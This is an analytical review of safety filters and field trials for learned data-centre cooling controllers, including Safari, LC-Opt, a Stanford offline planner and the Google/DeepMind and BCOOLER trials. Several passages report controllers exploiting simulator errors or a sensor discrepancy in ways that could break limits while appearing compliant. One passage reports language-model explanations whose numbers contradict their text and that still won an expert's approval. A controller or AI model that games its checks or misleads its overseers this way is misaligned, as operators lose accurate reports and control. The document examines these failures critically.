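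When the researchers held one random command for a whole episode, the fitted model predicted more accurately than when they changed the command at every step, but the filter protected less well. Cooling records often resemble the held-command data, because setpoints may stay the same for days. A small prediction error on a site's ordinary records is therefore weak evidence that a filter fitted to them will work.

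### Why the straight line fails in a data hall

Wang and colleagues, at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, tested this linear filter in simulated air-cooled halls, where it performed far worse. Once a hall has settled, its temperature follows this equation:

hot-zone temperature = supply temperature + constant × server power / airflow

Because airflow is in the denominator, the temperature rise does not change linearly with airflow. Suppose the air warms by 8 °C at 15 kg/s and by 12 °C at 10 kg/s. A straight line through these points predicts a rise of 16 °C at 5 kg/s, but the real rise would be 24 °C. With supply air at 15 °C and a hall limit of 32 °C, a linear filter would predict 31 °C and allow the command, but the hall would reach 39 °C.

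Wang and colleagues built a filter called Safari around the thermal equation instead:

1. Before it controls anything, the learned controller trains on the existing controller's records until it copies that controller's decisions. The same records supply the constants for the thermal equation.
2. Every 15 minutes, the learned controller proposes a supply temperature and an airflow, and the filter predicts the resulting hall temperature.
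3. If the prediction is above 32 °C, the filter searches for the nearest combination that meets the limit. In the version that searches a grid of possible commands, this takes at most 0.2 seconds.
4. The learned controller continues to learn while the filter corrects it.

The equation lets the filter predict conditions that are absent from the records. With only records of safe operation, its average error was below 0.9 °C, even in tests that included unsafe temperatures. A general-purpose neural network had large errors when trained only on safe records. Its error fell below 0.5 °C only after training on random commands, including ones that overheated the hall.

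The first test used a simple daily workload over 50 days, or 4,800 control decisions. The larger counts in this table are calculated from the percentages that Wang and colleagues give:

| Method | Breaches in 50 days | A quarter of breaches went over the limit by at least |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | About 500 | 14.5 °C |
| Switch to maximum cooling after a breach | About 360 | 7.6 °C |
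| Linear filter | About 500 | 2.3 °C |
| Safari-1, which assumes the hall settles within 15 minutes | About 450 | 1.5 °C |
| Safari-2, which calculates how the temperature changes over the 15 minutes | 5 | 0.8 °C |

The linear filter broke the limit about as often as the penalty did, but by much less. Safari-1's physics-based equation was not enough either. It was correct for a hall in steady conditions, but the cooling equipment could take longer than 15 minutes to reach its new settings.

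The second row shows a weak version of the Simplex design, which switched to the fallback only after the temperature had passed the safe limit. A monitor that switches earlier, as the design intends, could do much better.

### A real workload

In the simple test, server power stayed constant between decisions, so the filter did not have to allow for sudden changes. Wang and colleagues then used six days of records from a data centre with 4,000 servers, in which the load could change every minute. They added Safari-3, which assumes that server power will make the steepest rise previously recorded from its current level. They took these worst cases from four days of records and tested on the other two days, repeated.

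| Method | Total power | Breaches | Median excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 110.7 kW | Not reported | Not reported |
| Penalty in the reward | 79.5 kW | 3,446 | 4.5 °C |
| Safari-2 | 81.3 kW | 42 | 0.7 °C |
| Safari-3 | 82.2 kW | 18 | 0.3 °C |

Safari-3 used 3% more power than the controller with a penalty and had 99% fewer breaches. The extra power is small for such a large reduction in breaches, and the result is the best evidence here for adding a physics-based filter.

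The 18 remaining breaches have several likely causes. Four days of records may not include the steepest rise in load that a site will ever have. The filter also had no margin for its own prediction errors, because it accepted any command with a predicted temperature of up to 32 °C. It compared this limit with the average temperature over the 15 minutes, so a command would pass if the hall warmed steadily from 28 to 34 °C, which averages 31 °C.

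A lower limit inside the filter would help with all of these. Three-quarters of Safari-3's breaches were 0.73 °C or less, so a filter limit of 31 °C would probably have prevented most of them. It would also have used more energy, but the study doesn't show how much more.

### How much energy the filtered controllers saved

With the simple workload, Safari-2 cut the total power of a hall with chilled-water cooling by 26.4% in Singapore's climate and 22.7% in Chicago's. It saved 26.6% in a hall where refrigerant cools the air directly.

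These savings are relative to a simple controller that held the hall at a setpoint by adjusting only the supply temperature. The learned controller could also adjust the airflow. An operator who already optimises airflow, or whose racks have no fans to slow down, will probably save less.

*Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the study, added harder cases. One controller ran two halls with different setpoints and saved 18% to 19%, although temperatures varied more than in a single hall.

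Another test dropped the assumption that air temperature is the same throughout a hall. The researchers simulated the airflow around 299 servers and required the hot exhaust air to stay within 20 °C of the supply air. A full airflow simulation is too slow to check each command, so they ran it in advance and fitted a compact model to 96 of its results. The filtered controller saved about 14% compared with a PID controller. Without a filter, it saved about 15% but repeatedly broke the limit during training.

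According to the paper's conclusion, the filter ensured that the limit was met during training, but the detailed results show a few breaches when the filter used a linear compact model. With a neural network, it could "almost" keep the temperature difference within 20 °C. The test conditions were also favourable, because the same airflow simulator supplied the filter's data and simulated the hall. A real hall would also have leaks, blocked vents and faulty sensors.

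Wang and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing zero breaches is difficult because the load is partly random. They suggest a separate last defence, made up of sensors that check the hall every second and a standby cooling unit that sends cold air straight to the hot zone. With the filter in place, this backup would rarely be used.

### Ways to correct a command

Filters also differ in what they do with an unsafe command. In the invented coolant loop from the discussion of safety filters, suppose the coolant is at 44.5 °C and the limit is 45 °C. The valve opening must be at least 0.50, but the controller commands 0.10.

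- Masking, like a shield placed before the controller, leaves only openings of 0.5 or more to choose from.
- Replacing substitutes a fixed safe command. If that command is a fully open valve, the coolant falls to 44 °C.
- Projecting raises the opening to 0.5, and the coolant reaches exactly 45 °C.

Masking is easiest when the list of possible commands is short. Dalal and colleagues note that a classifier trained on past records could remove the unsafe ones. Replacing uses more cooling than necessary, but in this example it leaves a 1 °C margin for prediction errors. Projecting interferes least but leaves no margin, so the coolant exceeds the limit whenever the model's temperature prediction is slightly too low. Safari projects its commands, which is consistent with its few small breaches.

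### Filtering during training or afterwards

Engineers can train a controller without a filter and add one before deployment. This lets them use a finished controller and change the filter later without retraining. But the controller may depend on commands that the filter blocks. If it learned to let the coolant warm at night and cool it quickly in the morning, a filter that stops the warming early would put the plant in conditions that were rare in training. The plant could then waste energy even if it remained safe.

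Dalal and colleagues kept the filter on throughout training, which made their controllers learn faster. Without it, many episodes ended at a boundary before the controller had found the target. The filter also intervened less as training went on, because the controller learned to turn away from the walls by itself.

In the Singapore experiments, a controller that had learned to copy the conventional one caused no breaches in its first three days. From the fourth day to about the twentieth, it broke the limit as it tried new commands in search of savings. A controller that keeps learning on a live plant therefore needs a filter for as long as it explores, even if it starts out safe. Copying was still worthwhile because the controller took about 50 days to reach a level of performance that otherwise took about 400.

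Training with a filter can also leave the controller with too little information about its mistakes, as in the energy-storage system described earlier. Besides adding penalties, engineers can make the filter's correction part of the controller's neural network, so that training takes it into account. Wang and colleagues mention one such design for building cooling, but it relies on the same assumption of linear behaviour that failed in their simulated halls.

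The two groups' results show that training with a good filter is far safer than training with a penalty, but neither group compared it with adding a filter after training. Operators who use a filter at either stage should record how often it intervenes, because a rising number of corrections may be the first sign that the plant has changed.

### Liquid cooling at the scale of Frontier

*LC-Opt*, the simulation of the Frontier supercomputer, covers liquid cooling from groups of servers to the cooling towers. This makes it closer to a modern AI data centre than the studies above, which concern air cooling or toy problems.

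In *LC-Opt*, Naug and colleagues define the rack controller's reward as the negative of the server temperatures. Cooling the servers therefore always raises the reward, even when they are already cold, and the pump's energy use doesn't lower it. *LC-Opt* describes no filter that checks whether a command will overheat a server.

In a presentation of the work, Naug and colleagues compared seven control strategies, including a rule-based one that follows ASHRAE guidance. The best learned controller kept temperatures in the target range 95.6% of the time and cut the towers' energy use by 13%. Another learned controller, which could not adjust the valves to individual groups of servers, did so 64.9% of the time. This is strong evidence that which equipment a controller operates can matter more than how it was trained.

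Keeping servers within their temperature range 95.6% of the time, which the paper describes as near-perfect, is poor for a safety limit because the remaining 4.4% is about 63 minutes a day. The percentage also combines servers that were too hot with servers that were too cold, and it doesn't show the highest temperature. Two controllers could both score 95.6% even if one never went more than half a degree over the limit and the other would have made the chips hot enough to shut down.

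The researchers trained the best controller on 5 cabinets, then ran it on 25 without retraining. Its score fell only to 92.6%, while the rule-based controller's score dropped sharply. Engineers may therefore be able to train on a small section of a site, but the 25-cabinet system spent 107 minutes a day outside the range.

The valve controls made the largest difference to the results, but they are an addition to the original model of Frontier's cooling system. Agreement between the original model and Frontier's records would therefore not confirm how the new valves behave.

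### Language models as controllers

Operators may hesitate to use a controller whose decisions they cannot understand. Naug and colleagues therefore trained a language model to act as a controller and explain its decisions. They trained a separate controller by reinforcement learning, recorded its decisions in many situations, and adjusted the language model until it gave similar commands. They also made decision trees from the same records. An engineer can read a small tree in full, which is a more reliable way to find out what a controller will do than reading a language model's explanations.

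According to the presentation, the language models performed better than the controller they had copied, perhaps because copying smoothed out its erratic decisions. But a copy is trained on the original's mistakes as well as its good decisions, so it needs the same filter.

The explanations are less convincing. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *LLM Explanation and Guidance Evaluation* publishes 11 examples, each with a verdict from a human data-centre expert. The expert criticised the first as incomplete and approved of the other ten, but the numbers in several examples don't support the text:

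- In the first example, the three groups of servers are at 315.45, 314.04 and 311.25. If these are kelvin, the temperatures are about 42, 41 and 38 °C, and two of them are above the 40 °C at which *LC-Opt*'s target range ends. The explanation calls them tolerable and uses this to justify coolant at 40.95 °C. The expert agreed that they were moderate.
- In the second, the explanation describes the controller as moving coolant away from the second group, towards groups with more work. The second group actually has the highest heat load and receives 61% of the flow.
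- At step 5, the explanation blames a very low pressure setting for overcooling and recommends raising it. At step 22, it blames a very high one and recommends lowering it. Higher pressure normally pushes more coolant through the servers, so the advice at step 5 would increase the cooling. The expert approved of both.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise presents the language model as a check on the learned controller, but none of the examples of its advice shows it stopping a command that would overheat a server. All of them are about saving energy or redistributing coolant. A fluent explanation can persuade even an expert to accept a wrong command, so commands that operators issue on the model's advice should pass through the same filter as all others.

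### Zero breaches in a simulator learned from data

Safari and *LC-Opt* use simulators based on physical equations. A simulator can also be a neural network fitted to a site's records, which is easier to build, but a controller can more easily exploit its errors. *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient GPU Data-Center Cooling* (Chien, 2026), a student project at Stanford, shows this danger. It used 2022 records from Marconi100, a supercomputer with 980 nodes at the Italian computing centre CINECA, to fit five neural networks that predicted how temperatures and power would change every 10 seconds. It then used these networks to train and test new controllers.

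The best controller was a planner that tried 512 random sequences of commands at each step and chose the one with the highest predicted reward. Over 64 five-minute test episodes, it used 8.15% less cooling energy than the site's PID controller and had no temperature breaches.

The planner achieved this by running the plant under conditions that the records barely cover. It ran the pump at 51% to 67% of full speed, whereas the PID controller kept it near 100%. Flow falls roughly in proportion to pump speed, so coolant that used to warm by 5 °C would warm by about 7.5 to 10 °C. The planner also moved both liquid valves towards their lower limits, which would reduce the flow further.

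The simulator had almost no data on these effects, and its networks started training from the prediction that nothing changes in the next 10 seconds. If the records contain no case of a slow pump causing the plant to heat up, the simulator may predict steady temperatures at any pump speed. A planner that searches for cheap commands will exploit this kind of error.

Chien checks the simulator by comparing scores for the recorded commands, which were −7.94 in the simulator and −7.98 according to the real data. The project concludes that the savings don't result from errors in the model. But the comparison covers only commands that the PID controller really gave, so it doesn't show whether the simulator is accurate for others, such as running a pump at half speed.

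A more cautious controller, which stayed close to the recorded commands, improved the score by 0.02. This result is also in doubt, because the difference between the simulator and the real data is twice as large. The accompanying 0.3% energy saving was not statistically significant.

Part of the 8.15% may also come from an assumption about free cooling, which relies on cold outdoor air instead of a chiller. The planner used more free cooling, but the developers had set its effect on chiller power by hand because the records didn't separate the free-cooling valve's commanded position from its measured position.

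Chien describes 27 °C as the ASHRAE A2 limit for air entering a server, but it is the top of the recommended range for that class. The allowable range extends to 35 °C, so the planner met a stricter limit than the A2 maximum. Because the limit applies only to incoming air, having zero violations doesn't rule out hot GPUs or throttling.

The tests were also short. The 64 episodes averaged five minutes each, for a total of 5 hours and 20 minutes, and each began from recorded conditions. A building's water loop can take longer than five minutes to warm up, so a command that looks safe at the end of an episode might cause a breach later.

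Chien acknowledges that the savings are simulated and that a real plant would need interlocks and a trial period in which the controller makes recommendations without acting on them. Such a trial would test the simulator's forecasts for the commands the plant actually receives, but it wouldn't show what happens at half pump speed. To find out, engineers have to slow the real pump in small steps, with a fallback ready, and compare the temperatures with the forecast at each step. Until they do, an action limit should keep the planner within the pump speeds the records cover.

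## Live trials at Google and in two commercial facilities

Between 2016 and 2021, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind used learned controllers to advise on or run the cooling at air-cooled data centres, a university campus and a mixed-use building. None of these sites had liquid-cooled AI racks, but the trials are still relevant because engineers had to work out how to let a learned controller operate real equipment safely. Later designs, including NVIDIA's guide for building management systems, use similar protections.

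### From forecasts to advice

The work began with *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization* (Gao, 2014), which describes a neural network trained on Google's operating records to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE). PUE is the energy the whole building uses divided by the energy its computers use, so at a PUE of 1.1, cooling and other overheads add 10% to the computers' consumption. The network's average error was 0.004, which at that PUE is about 0.4% of the total but 4% of the overhead, the only part a cooling controller can reduce.

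Google didn't let this model control anything. Google's Joe Kava still wanted engineers to review the model's recommendations, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Google Using Machine Learning to Boost Data Center Efficiency*.

*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, criticises the field for rarely connecting forecasts to actions that save energy. Google made this connection in 2016, when *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) announced a system that recommended settings to the operators of a live data centre. One group of neural networks predicted future PUE. Two more groups predicted the site's temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software could simulate each recommendation and check it against the operating limits.

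*Optimizing data center controls using neural networks* (Evans, Gao and colleagues, 2020), a patent for which DeepMind applied in January 2017, gives the steps:

1. The software lists possible combinations of settings, such as the cooling towers' temperature setpoint, the position of a bypass valve, the pump speed and the number of cooling units running. It divides continuous settings into steps, so a valve might have 21 positions. Five settings with 21 positions each would give about four million combinations.
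2. For each combination, the constraint models predict temperature and pressure over the next hour. The software discards any combination that they expect to break a limit.
3. Several networks, each trained on a different sample of records, predict the PUE of the remaining combinations.
4. The software ranks the combinations and sends the best one to an operator or directly to the control system.

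The ranking takes account of how much the networks disagree:

adjusted PUE = average predicted PUE + λ × standard deviation of the predictions

The designer chooses λ, the weight given to disagreement among the networks' predictions. Suppose λ is 1 and one combination has an average prediction of 1.100 with a standard deviation of 0.020, while another has 1.110 with 0.002. The adjusted values are 1.120 and 1.112, so the software selects the second combination, which has the lower value. To explore, the software subtracts the standard deviation instead. The values are then 1.080 and 1.108, so it selects the first combination, and the plant gathers data where the networks' predictions are least certain.

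Evans and Gao reported a 40% cut in cooling energy and a 15% cut in the PUE overhead. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, a 15% smaller overhead would lower the PUE to 1.102 and reduce the building's total energy use by about 1.6%.

The published evidence is a graph of one typical day of testing. PUE dropped when operators turned the recommendations on and rose again when they turned them off. The weather is unlikely to have changed at exactly those moments, so the graph is good evidence that the settings saved energy. However, one day cannot establish an average, and the announcement describes the saving both as "up to" 40% and as a consistent 40%. It also does not report the temperatures and pressures that the settings produced.

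### Direct control and its eight mechanisms

Operators learned from the recommendations but found them too much effort to carry out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that replaced the recommendations at several Google data centres. Every five minutes, cloud software read thousands of sensors, chose the settings with the lowest predicted energy use and sent them to the site, where the local control system checked and applied them.

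This removed the operator who had reviewed each recommendation. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, most of them in a single sentence, so the faults in the right-hand column are illustrations:

| Mechanism | What it does | A fault it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Removes actions in which the AI has low confidence | Settings that the records barely cover |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each command in the cloud and again on site | An out-of-date limit in one of the two places |
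| Continuous monitoring | Watches for broken safety limits | A command that passed both checks but overheated the hall |
| Automatic failover | Moves the plant to a neutral state if the AI breaks a limit | An operator who doesn't notice the breach |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover | Pumps and valves that jump to new positions |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud and the site in contact | A lost network connection |
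| Rules and heuristics | Run the plant when the AI does not | A long outage of the cloud software |
| Human override | Lets operators leave AI control at any time | A problem that no automatic check anticipated |

Verification matters most because it happens before any equipment moves. The cloud software checks its chosen action against limits that the data centre's operators have defined, and the local control system then checks it against its own limits. If engineers fitted a weaker hose and lowered the maximum pressure in the local system but not in the cloud, the cloud would approve a command for the old pressure and the local system would reject it. The local check would also catch a command that a software fault had altered on the way.

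Both checks would pass a dangerous command if operators had entered the same wrong limit in both systems, or if both systems used the same faulty sensor. Gamble and Gao don't explain whether the local system forecasts the effect of a command or only compares its values with fixed bounds. If it only compares values, the site has two checks on its action limits but only one forecast to protect its state limits.

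The failover takes over only after the AI has broken a limit. In the Singapore simulations, this approach still allowed hundreds of breaches. Google's earlier checks should make failovers rare, but the announcement doesn't report how many occurred.

A smooth transfer also takes time. If a valve must move from 20% to 80% open at 10 percentage points a minute, the transfer lasts six minutes. A building's water loop can usually tolerate that delay, but liquid-cooled racks would need a faster response that runs outside the five-minute cycle.

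### Giving up savings for a narrower range

Google confined the system to a narrower operating range than the plant allowed, and Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this reduced the energy savings. For instance, if a plant could safely use tower water between 15 and 30 °C, the AI might be allowed only 18 to 25 °C. Settings inside the narrower range are more likely to resemble past operation, which supplied the networks' training data. The narrower range also limits the harm from a wrong prediction, because even the most extreme permitted command is moderate.

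Google planned to widen the controller's operating range as the technology matured. It didn't publish the range, the order in which it would relax the limits or the evidence it would require first. Operators who copy this approach will need their own rule, such as widening one limit at a time, each after a month without a breach.

Even with this restriction, the reported improvement in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later, while the number of training examples rose from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the additional data. This is plausible, but they compared the AI with the sites' historical performance, so changes in weather, workload or equipment could account for part of the gain. Running the old and new controllers on alternate days would have separated the AI's effect from these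 changes.

Dan Fuenffinger, a Google data-centre operator, said the AI learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. In a liquid-cooled hall, the same approach could bring the coolant close to the dew point, so the lower temperature limit needs enforcing as strictly as the upper one.

### Three hours of exploration on a live server floor

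Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, tested a much simpler learned controller on the server floor of a large Google data centre. It managed many dozens of air handling units, which cool air by blowing it across pipes of cold water and then send the air to the servers. The controller adjusted each unit's fan speed and valve opening to hold the temperature of the air entering the servers, and the difference in air pressure across them, at setpoints.

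The controller used a linear model with 30-second steps:

next state = weighted sum of the last five states + weighted sum of the last five commands + weighted latest disturbances

The disturbances were the servers' power and the temperature of the incoming water. The researchers assumed that each sensor responded only to nearby units, and they used the same weights wherever the floor's layout repeated. Both choices reduced the number of weights the model had to learn. The researchers also used the median reading of each group of sensors, which stops one failed sensor from distorting the controller's input.

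At first the model predicted no change at all. To teach it, the researchers varied every fan and valve at random for three hours:

next command = present command + random step, kept within the permitted range

The permitted range came from records of past operation, and a second limit capped the size of each step to protect the hardware. For example, if a fan may run at 40% to 80% and change by up to 5 percentage points per step, a random step of +4 points from 78% takes it only to 80%. On a working server floor, the range had to be narrow enough that no combination of random commands would overheat the servers.

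After exploring, the controller switched to model-predictive control and replanned every 30 seconds. The same two limits still applied, because the formula that produced each command could not give a value outside them. Temperature had only a soft constraint, a penalty for the squared distance from the setpoint.

The model learned more from the three hours of random commands than from a week of ordinary records, although the week contained 56 times as much data. The existing controllers kept conditions so steady that the records barely showed what each fan and valve could do. In matching conditions, cooling cost 110.2 units with the model trained on random commands and 117.9 with the one trained on ordinary records. It cost 140.4 with a third model, trained on three hours in which the controller always chose the commands it currently estimated to be best. The water entering the air handling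 units was somewhat warmer in that test, which may explain some of the difference.

### How the linear model compared with PID control

Lazic and colleagues ran their controller for one day and compared it with a week of the site's PID control. For this test, both regulated the temperature of the air leaving the cooling units. The costs below combine fan power and water use on the learned controller's own scale:

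| Incoming water | Server load | Cost with PID | Cost with learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5 °C or below | 70% or below | 95.3 | 106.4 |
| Above 20.5 °C | 70% or below | 107.9 | 104.9 |
| 20.5 °C or below | Above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 |
| All conditions | All loads | 142.2 | 116.7 |

PID control was cheaper when the load was light and the water cool, but the learned controller was much cheaper at heavy load because it coordinated all the units. PID control operated each unit independently, so some could run at full capacity while neighbouring units did little.

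The overall cost fell by 18% on the controller's scale but by only 6% in money. A version that directly controlled the air entering the servers saved about 9%. Money is the better measure for an operator, because the controller's scale exaggerates the cost of running a fan or valve hard.

The researchers compared costs using only readings close to the temperature and pressure setpoints. This made the comparison fairer, since a controller can save energy by letting the servers get warmer. But the filter also excluded about a quarter of each controller's data, including the largest deviations, which matter most for safety. PID control held the temperature closer to its setpoint. The paper does not report the number of breaches for either method.

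NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published the reviews of the paper. One reviewer considered the theoretical contribution limited and asked whether anyone had monitored temperatures at critical points during exploration or had relied only on small steps. The paper describes limits on range and step size but no temperature at which exploration would have stopped. Another reviewer wanted a comparison with DeepMind's system. A direct comparison would have been difficult because DeepMind's system controlled different equipment, the central water plant.

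Engineers who repeat the exploration at another site should add a temperature limit that ends it automatically. They will also need to check the linear model after any large change in load or airflow.

### How BCOOLER chose a command

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) gives the most detailed account of these trials. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane, which supplied the building management systems, to adapt Google's data-centre method to the chiller plants of two other facilities. One plant cooled several university buildings, and the other cooled a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. These plants were harder to control than Google's because they had several chillers to coordinate and demand changed as people came and went.

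The controller, called BCOOLER, chose 12 settings every five minutes. They included chiller temperatures, water flow and the number of pumps running. It had to respect 59 action limits and 24 state limits, and it had about a minute to decide:

1. It generated possible commands, discarding those that broke an action limit. A coarse grid of settings would have contained about 10 million combinations. Applying the limits while building the list reduced it to around 100,000.
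2. Ten neural networks predicted the effect of each command over the next 15 minutes. They forecast the energy use and the highest or lowest value of each of the 24 limited quantities.
3. BCOOLER rejected every command for which any forecast, plus an allowance for uncertainty, exceeded its limit.
4. From the remaining commands, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions it explored, favouring promising commands whose effects were less certain. These had to pass the same checks.
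5. If no command remained, it returned control to the site's own rules.

For a maximum temperature, the test in the third step was:

average prediction + α × standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ limit

Luo and colleagues set α to 1, so BCOOLER adds one standard deviation to the average prediction before checking it against the limit. Suppose the chilled water must stay at or below 7.2 °C. A command with an average prediction of 7.0 °C and a standard deviation of 0.1 °C passes, at 7.1 °C. BCOOLER rejects a command with a cooler average of 6.9 °C but a standard deviation of 0.4 °C, because the networks' predictions for it vary more and the total is 7.3 °C.

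One standard deviation is a modest allowance. If prediction errors were normally distributed with that spread, a command that only just passed would still break the limit about 16% of the time. The standard deviation also measures only how much the ten networks' predictions differ. The networks learned from the same records, so they could all predict nearly the same wrong temperature.

Searching so many commands adds to this risk. If the networks wrongly approved just 0.1% of 100,000 candidates, 100 unsafe commands would remain. BCOOLER was looking for the command with the lowest predicted energy use, and some of the unsafe ones would probably have low predictions because they cooled the building too little. A larger α would remove more of these commands but also reject more safe ones.

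### Who could take control back

The site's rule-based controller ran the plant by default. BCOOLER could send commands only after a BMS operator had switched on AI control. Even then, the BMS could change commands that failed its own safety checks before they reached the equipment.

AI control ended automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce a command. Luo's team and Trane could also end it by hand whenever either was uncomfortable with BCOOLER's decisions, and Trane then had to switch it back on manually. Requiring a manual restart gives engineers time to find the cause of a fault that an automatic restart could put the plant through repeatedly.

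Unlike many emergency controllers, this fallback ran the plant regularly throughout the trial, so the engineers knew that it worked in current conditions and that the plant could switch between the two controllers.

### The trials and their savings

Each trial lasted three months, during a transition between warm and cool weather. BCOOLER and the site's rules controlled the plant on alternate days, so both ran in similar weather and on a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. Luo and colleagues excluded data from the first two hours after every change of controller, so that water cooled under one would not improve the other's results. They then compared the two controllers over hours with similar outdoor temperatures and building loads.

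The overall saving was an average of the savings in each set of conditions, weighted by how often those conditions occurred. For example, if BCOOLER saved 15% in mild conditions, which occurred 60% of the time, and 5% the rest of the time, the overall saving would be 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 5% = 11%.

Measured savings were about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, assigns the 9% to the university and the 13% to the mixed-use building, following the order in which the paper introduces them. Engineers had tuned the sites' existing rules before the trials, so BCOOLER was compared with a stronger baseline than it would be in many buildings.

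BCOOLER saved most when the weather was cool and the load was low. On hot, busy days the equipment ran close to full capacity, so there was less to optimise. AI training can keep a data centre near full load for weeks, so BCOOLER would probably save less there than its average in these buildings.

Part of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder. They supplied colder water to the chillers, which then needed less power, and the plant used less power overall. The site's rules held that water at a fixed setpoint, which prevented this saving.

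Savings also grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest more training data, software repairs and cooler autumn weather as possible reasons. They had no time to test each change separately, so it is unclear which parts of BCOOLER produced the savings.

### Reported breaches

BCOOLER sometimes broke state limits. Luo and colleagues report that it satisfied them most of the time, about as often as the site's own rules did. Their chart gives an average for each limit over one of the two trials. They don't report the number of breaches, how long each lasted or how far it went over the limit.

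Some breaches occurred because engineers had set a few limits so tight that both BCOOLER and the site's rule-based controller broke them. The team worked with Trane to correct these limits. Comparing the two controllers is useful here because BCOOLER's breach count alone would have made it seem at fault for limits that the plant could not meet.

The comparison is less reassuring for an AI data centre. Water that is slightly too warm for ten minutes may go unnoticed in a shopping centre, and Luo and colleagues confirm that the sites allowed some small violations.

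Three months is also too short to rule out rare failures. BCOOLER was in control on about 45 days at each site. Even with no serious breach in that time, a site could exclude, with 95% confidence, only rates above one serious breach every 15 days (the usual estimate of the maximum daily rate is three divided by the number of days). To exclude a rate above one a year, a site would need about three years of AI control without a serious breach. A similar calculation would apply to Google's 2018 system, but its total running time and breaches are not public.

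### Manual fixes

The engineers made many corrections while BCOOLER was in use:

| Problem | How the team found it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions hardly changed when the command changed | Tests that altered one setting at a time | Chose inputs separately for each group of predictions and trained on BCOOLER's own data |
| Action limits conflicted and left no possible command | BCOOLER produced nothing | Traced the conflict and corrected the limits with Trane |
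| Limits blocked commands that the site's rules already used | Comparison of the two controllers' decisions | Relaxed the limits with Trane |
| Starting or stopping a chiller had effects beyond the 15-minute forecast | Knowledge of the equipment | Let hand-written rules choose the number of chillers |
| Sensors stuck, gave impossible values or used the wrong units | Automatic checks, and sometimes BCOOLER's removal from control | Repaired the readings or left them out |

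The first problem could have made the safety check meaningless. Because the site's rules had kept many settings constant, a network can predict temperature accurately from the weather and the load without using the proposed command. It then forecasts almost the same temperature for every command, so the check passes or rejects nearly all of them. A low average error on past records would not reveal that the network has this fault.

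The team therefore wrote dozens of tests from engineering knowledge. One changed the chiller setpoint by 0.5 °F (about 0.3 °C) and compared the predicted change in energy with the expected one. The team relied mainly on the test results to decide whether to deploy a new model. It accepted a higher average error on the records to get a model that responded correctly to commands. Such tests are useful for any learned safety filter, and operators can run them before giving the filter access to a plant.

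The team also discarded the records from the site's rules, although it had about ten times as many of these as records from BCOOLER. Lazic and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about steady operating data.

Unit mistakes are easy to make and can disable a limit. If a limit of 45 is in degrees Fahrenheit (7.2 °C) but the sensor reports in Celsius, the software would accept water at 20 °C, which is far too warm, because 20 is below 45.

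Relaxing a limit requires more caution, because a limit that stops a controller from saving energy may be unnecessary or may protect equipment in an undocumented way. Luo and colleagues made these changes with Trane's specialists, which is a sensible safeguard. An operator should also record the reason for each change and test the new limit on the plant.

### What BCOOLER could guarantee

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they could guarantee the action limits but not the state limits, which held only if the prediction was right. Weather and building load were partly random, and a command could affect temperatures long after BCOOLER had sent it.

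The researchers considered writing the state limits as penalties but found it very hard to get suitable penalty values from the building managers. A manager can easily recognise an unacceptable temperature but may not be able to say how many kilowatt-hours avoiding it would be worth. The limits could also be complicated. One maximum temperature depended on six other measurements and settings, some of which changed over time.

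Faulty sensors weaken the guarantee further. In one case, the sensor inside a chiller read 1.1 °C higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 7.2 °C. With the chiller set to 7.2 °C, the supply sensor would have shown 6.1 °C. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 8.3 °C, which brought the supply reading to the 7.2 °C limit and saved energy.

This was a clever correction if the chiller's sensor was wrong. If the supply sensor was wrong, the water was really at 8.3 °C, and BCOOLER was exceeding the limit while appearing in the records to comply. The disagreement alone does not establish which sensor was correct, but technicians did recalibrate some chiller sensors, which suggests that those were at fault in at least one case. Recalibration also makes the learned correction wrong, because the same 8.3 °C setpoint would then produce water at 8.3 °C. An operator who recalibrates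 a sensor should therefore suspend AI control until engineers have checked the model against the new readings.

### How far to trust the developers' results

Every result here comes from people who built or supplied the system. Lazic and colleagues worked at Google, and Luo's co-authors came from DeepMind, Google and Trane. Rawat's account of BCOOLER is independent, but it summarises Luo's paper and adds no measurements.

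The developers can reply that the trial design made favourable results harder to obtain, because BCOOLER alternated with rules that engineers had just improved. The paper also describes BCOOLER's faults at length. Both points make its savings more credible than those in the 2016 and 2018 announcements, which compare the AI with one day's readings or with past performance. But neither replaces a published log of breaches that outsiders could check. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* argues more broadly that evidence from deployments has not kept up with increasingly sophisticated algorithms.

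Researchers also disagree about whether Google's 2018 system used reinforcement learning. Su and colleagues list it as a real-world case of reinforcement learning. Rawat includes BCOOLER but would include the 2018 system only if a public primary source showed that its controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. Gamble and Gao describe networks that predict the results of possible actions and software that chooses among those actions, which is consistent with either method.

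Luo and colleagues offer the best evidence for calling the 2018 system reinforcement learning. They describe BCOOLER's core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres, and say it qualifies because the networks learn each day from the results of the controller's latest decisions, and the improved predictions change its next decisions. This cycle is a form of policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method. Their account supports Su's classification, but they don't describe the 2018 system in enough detail to settle the matter.

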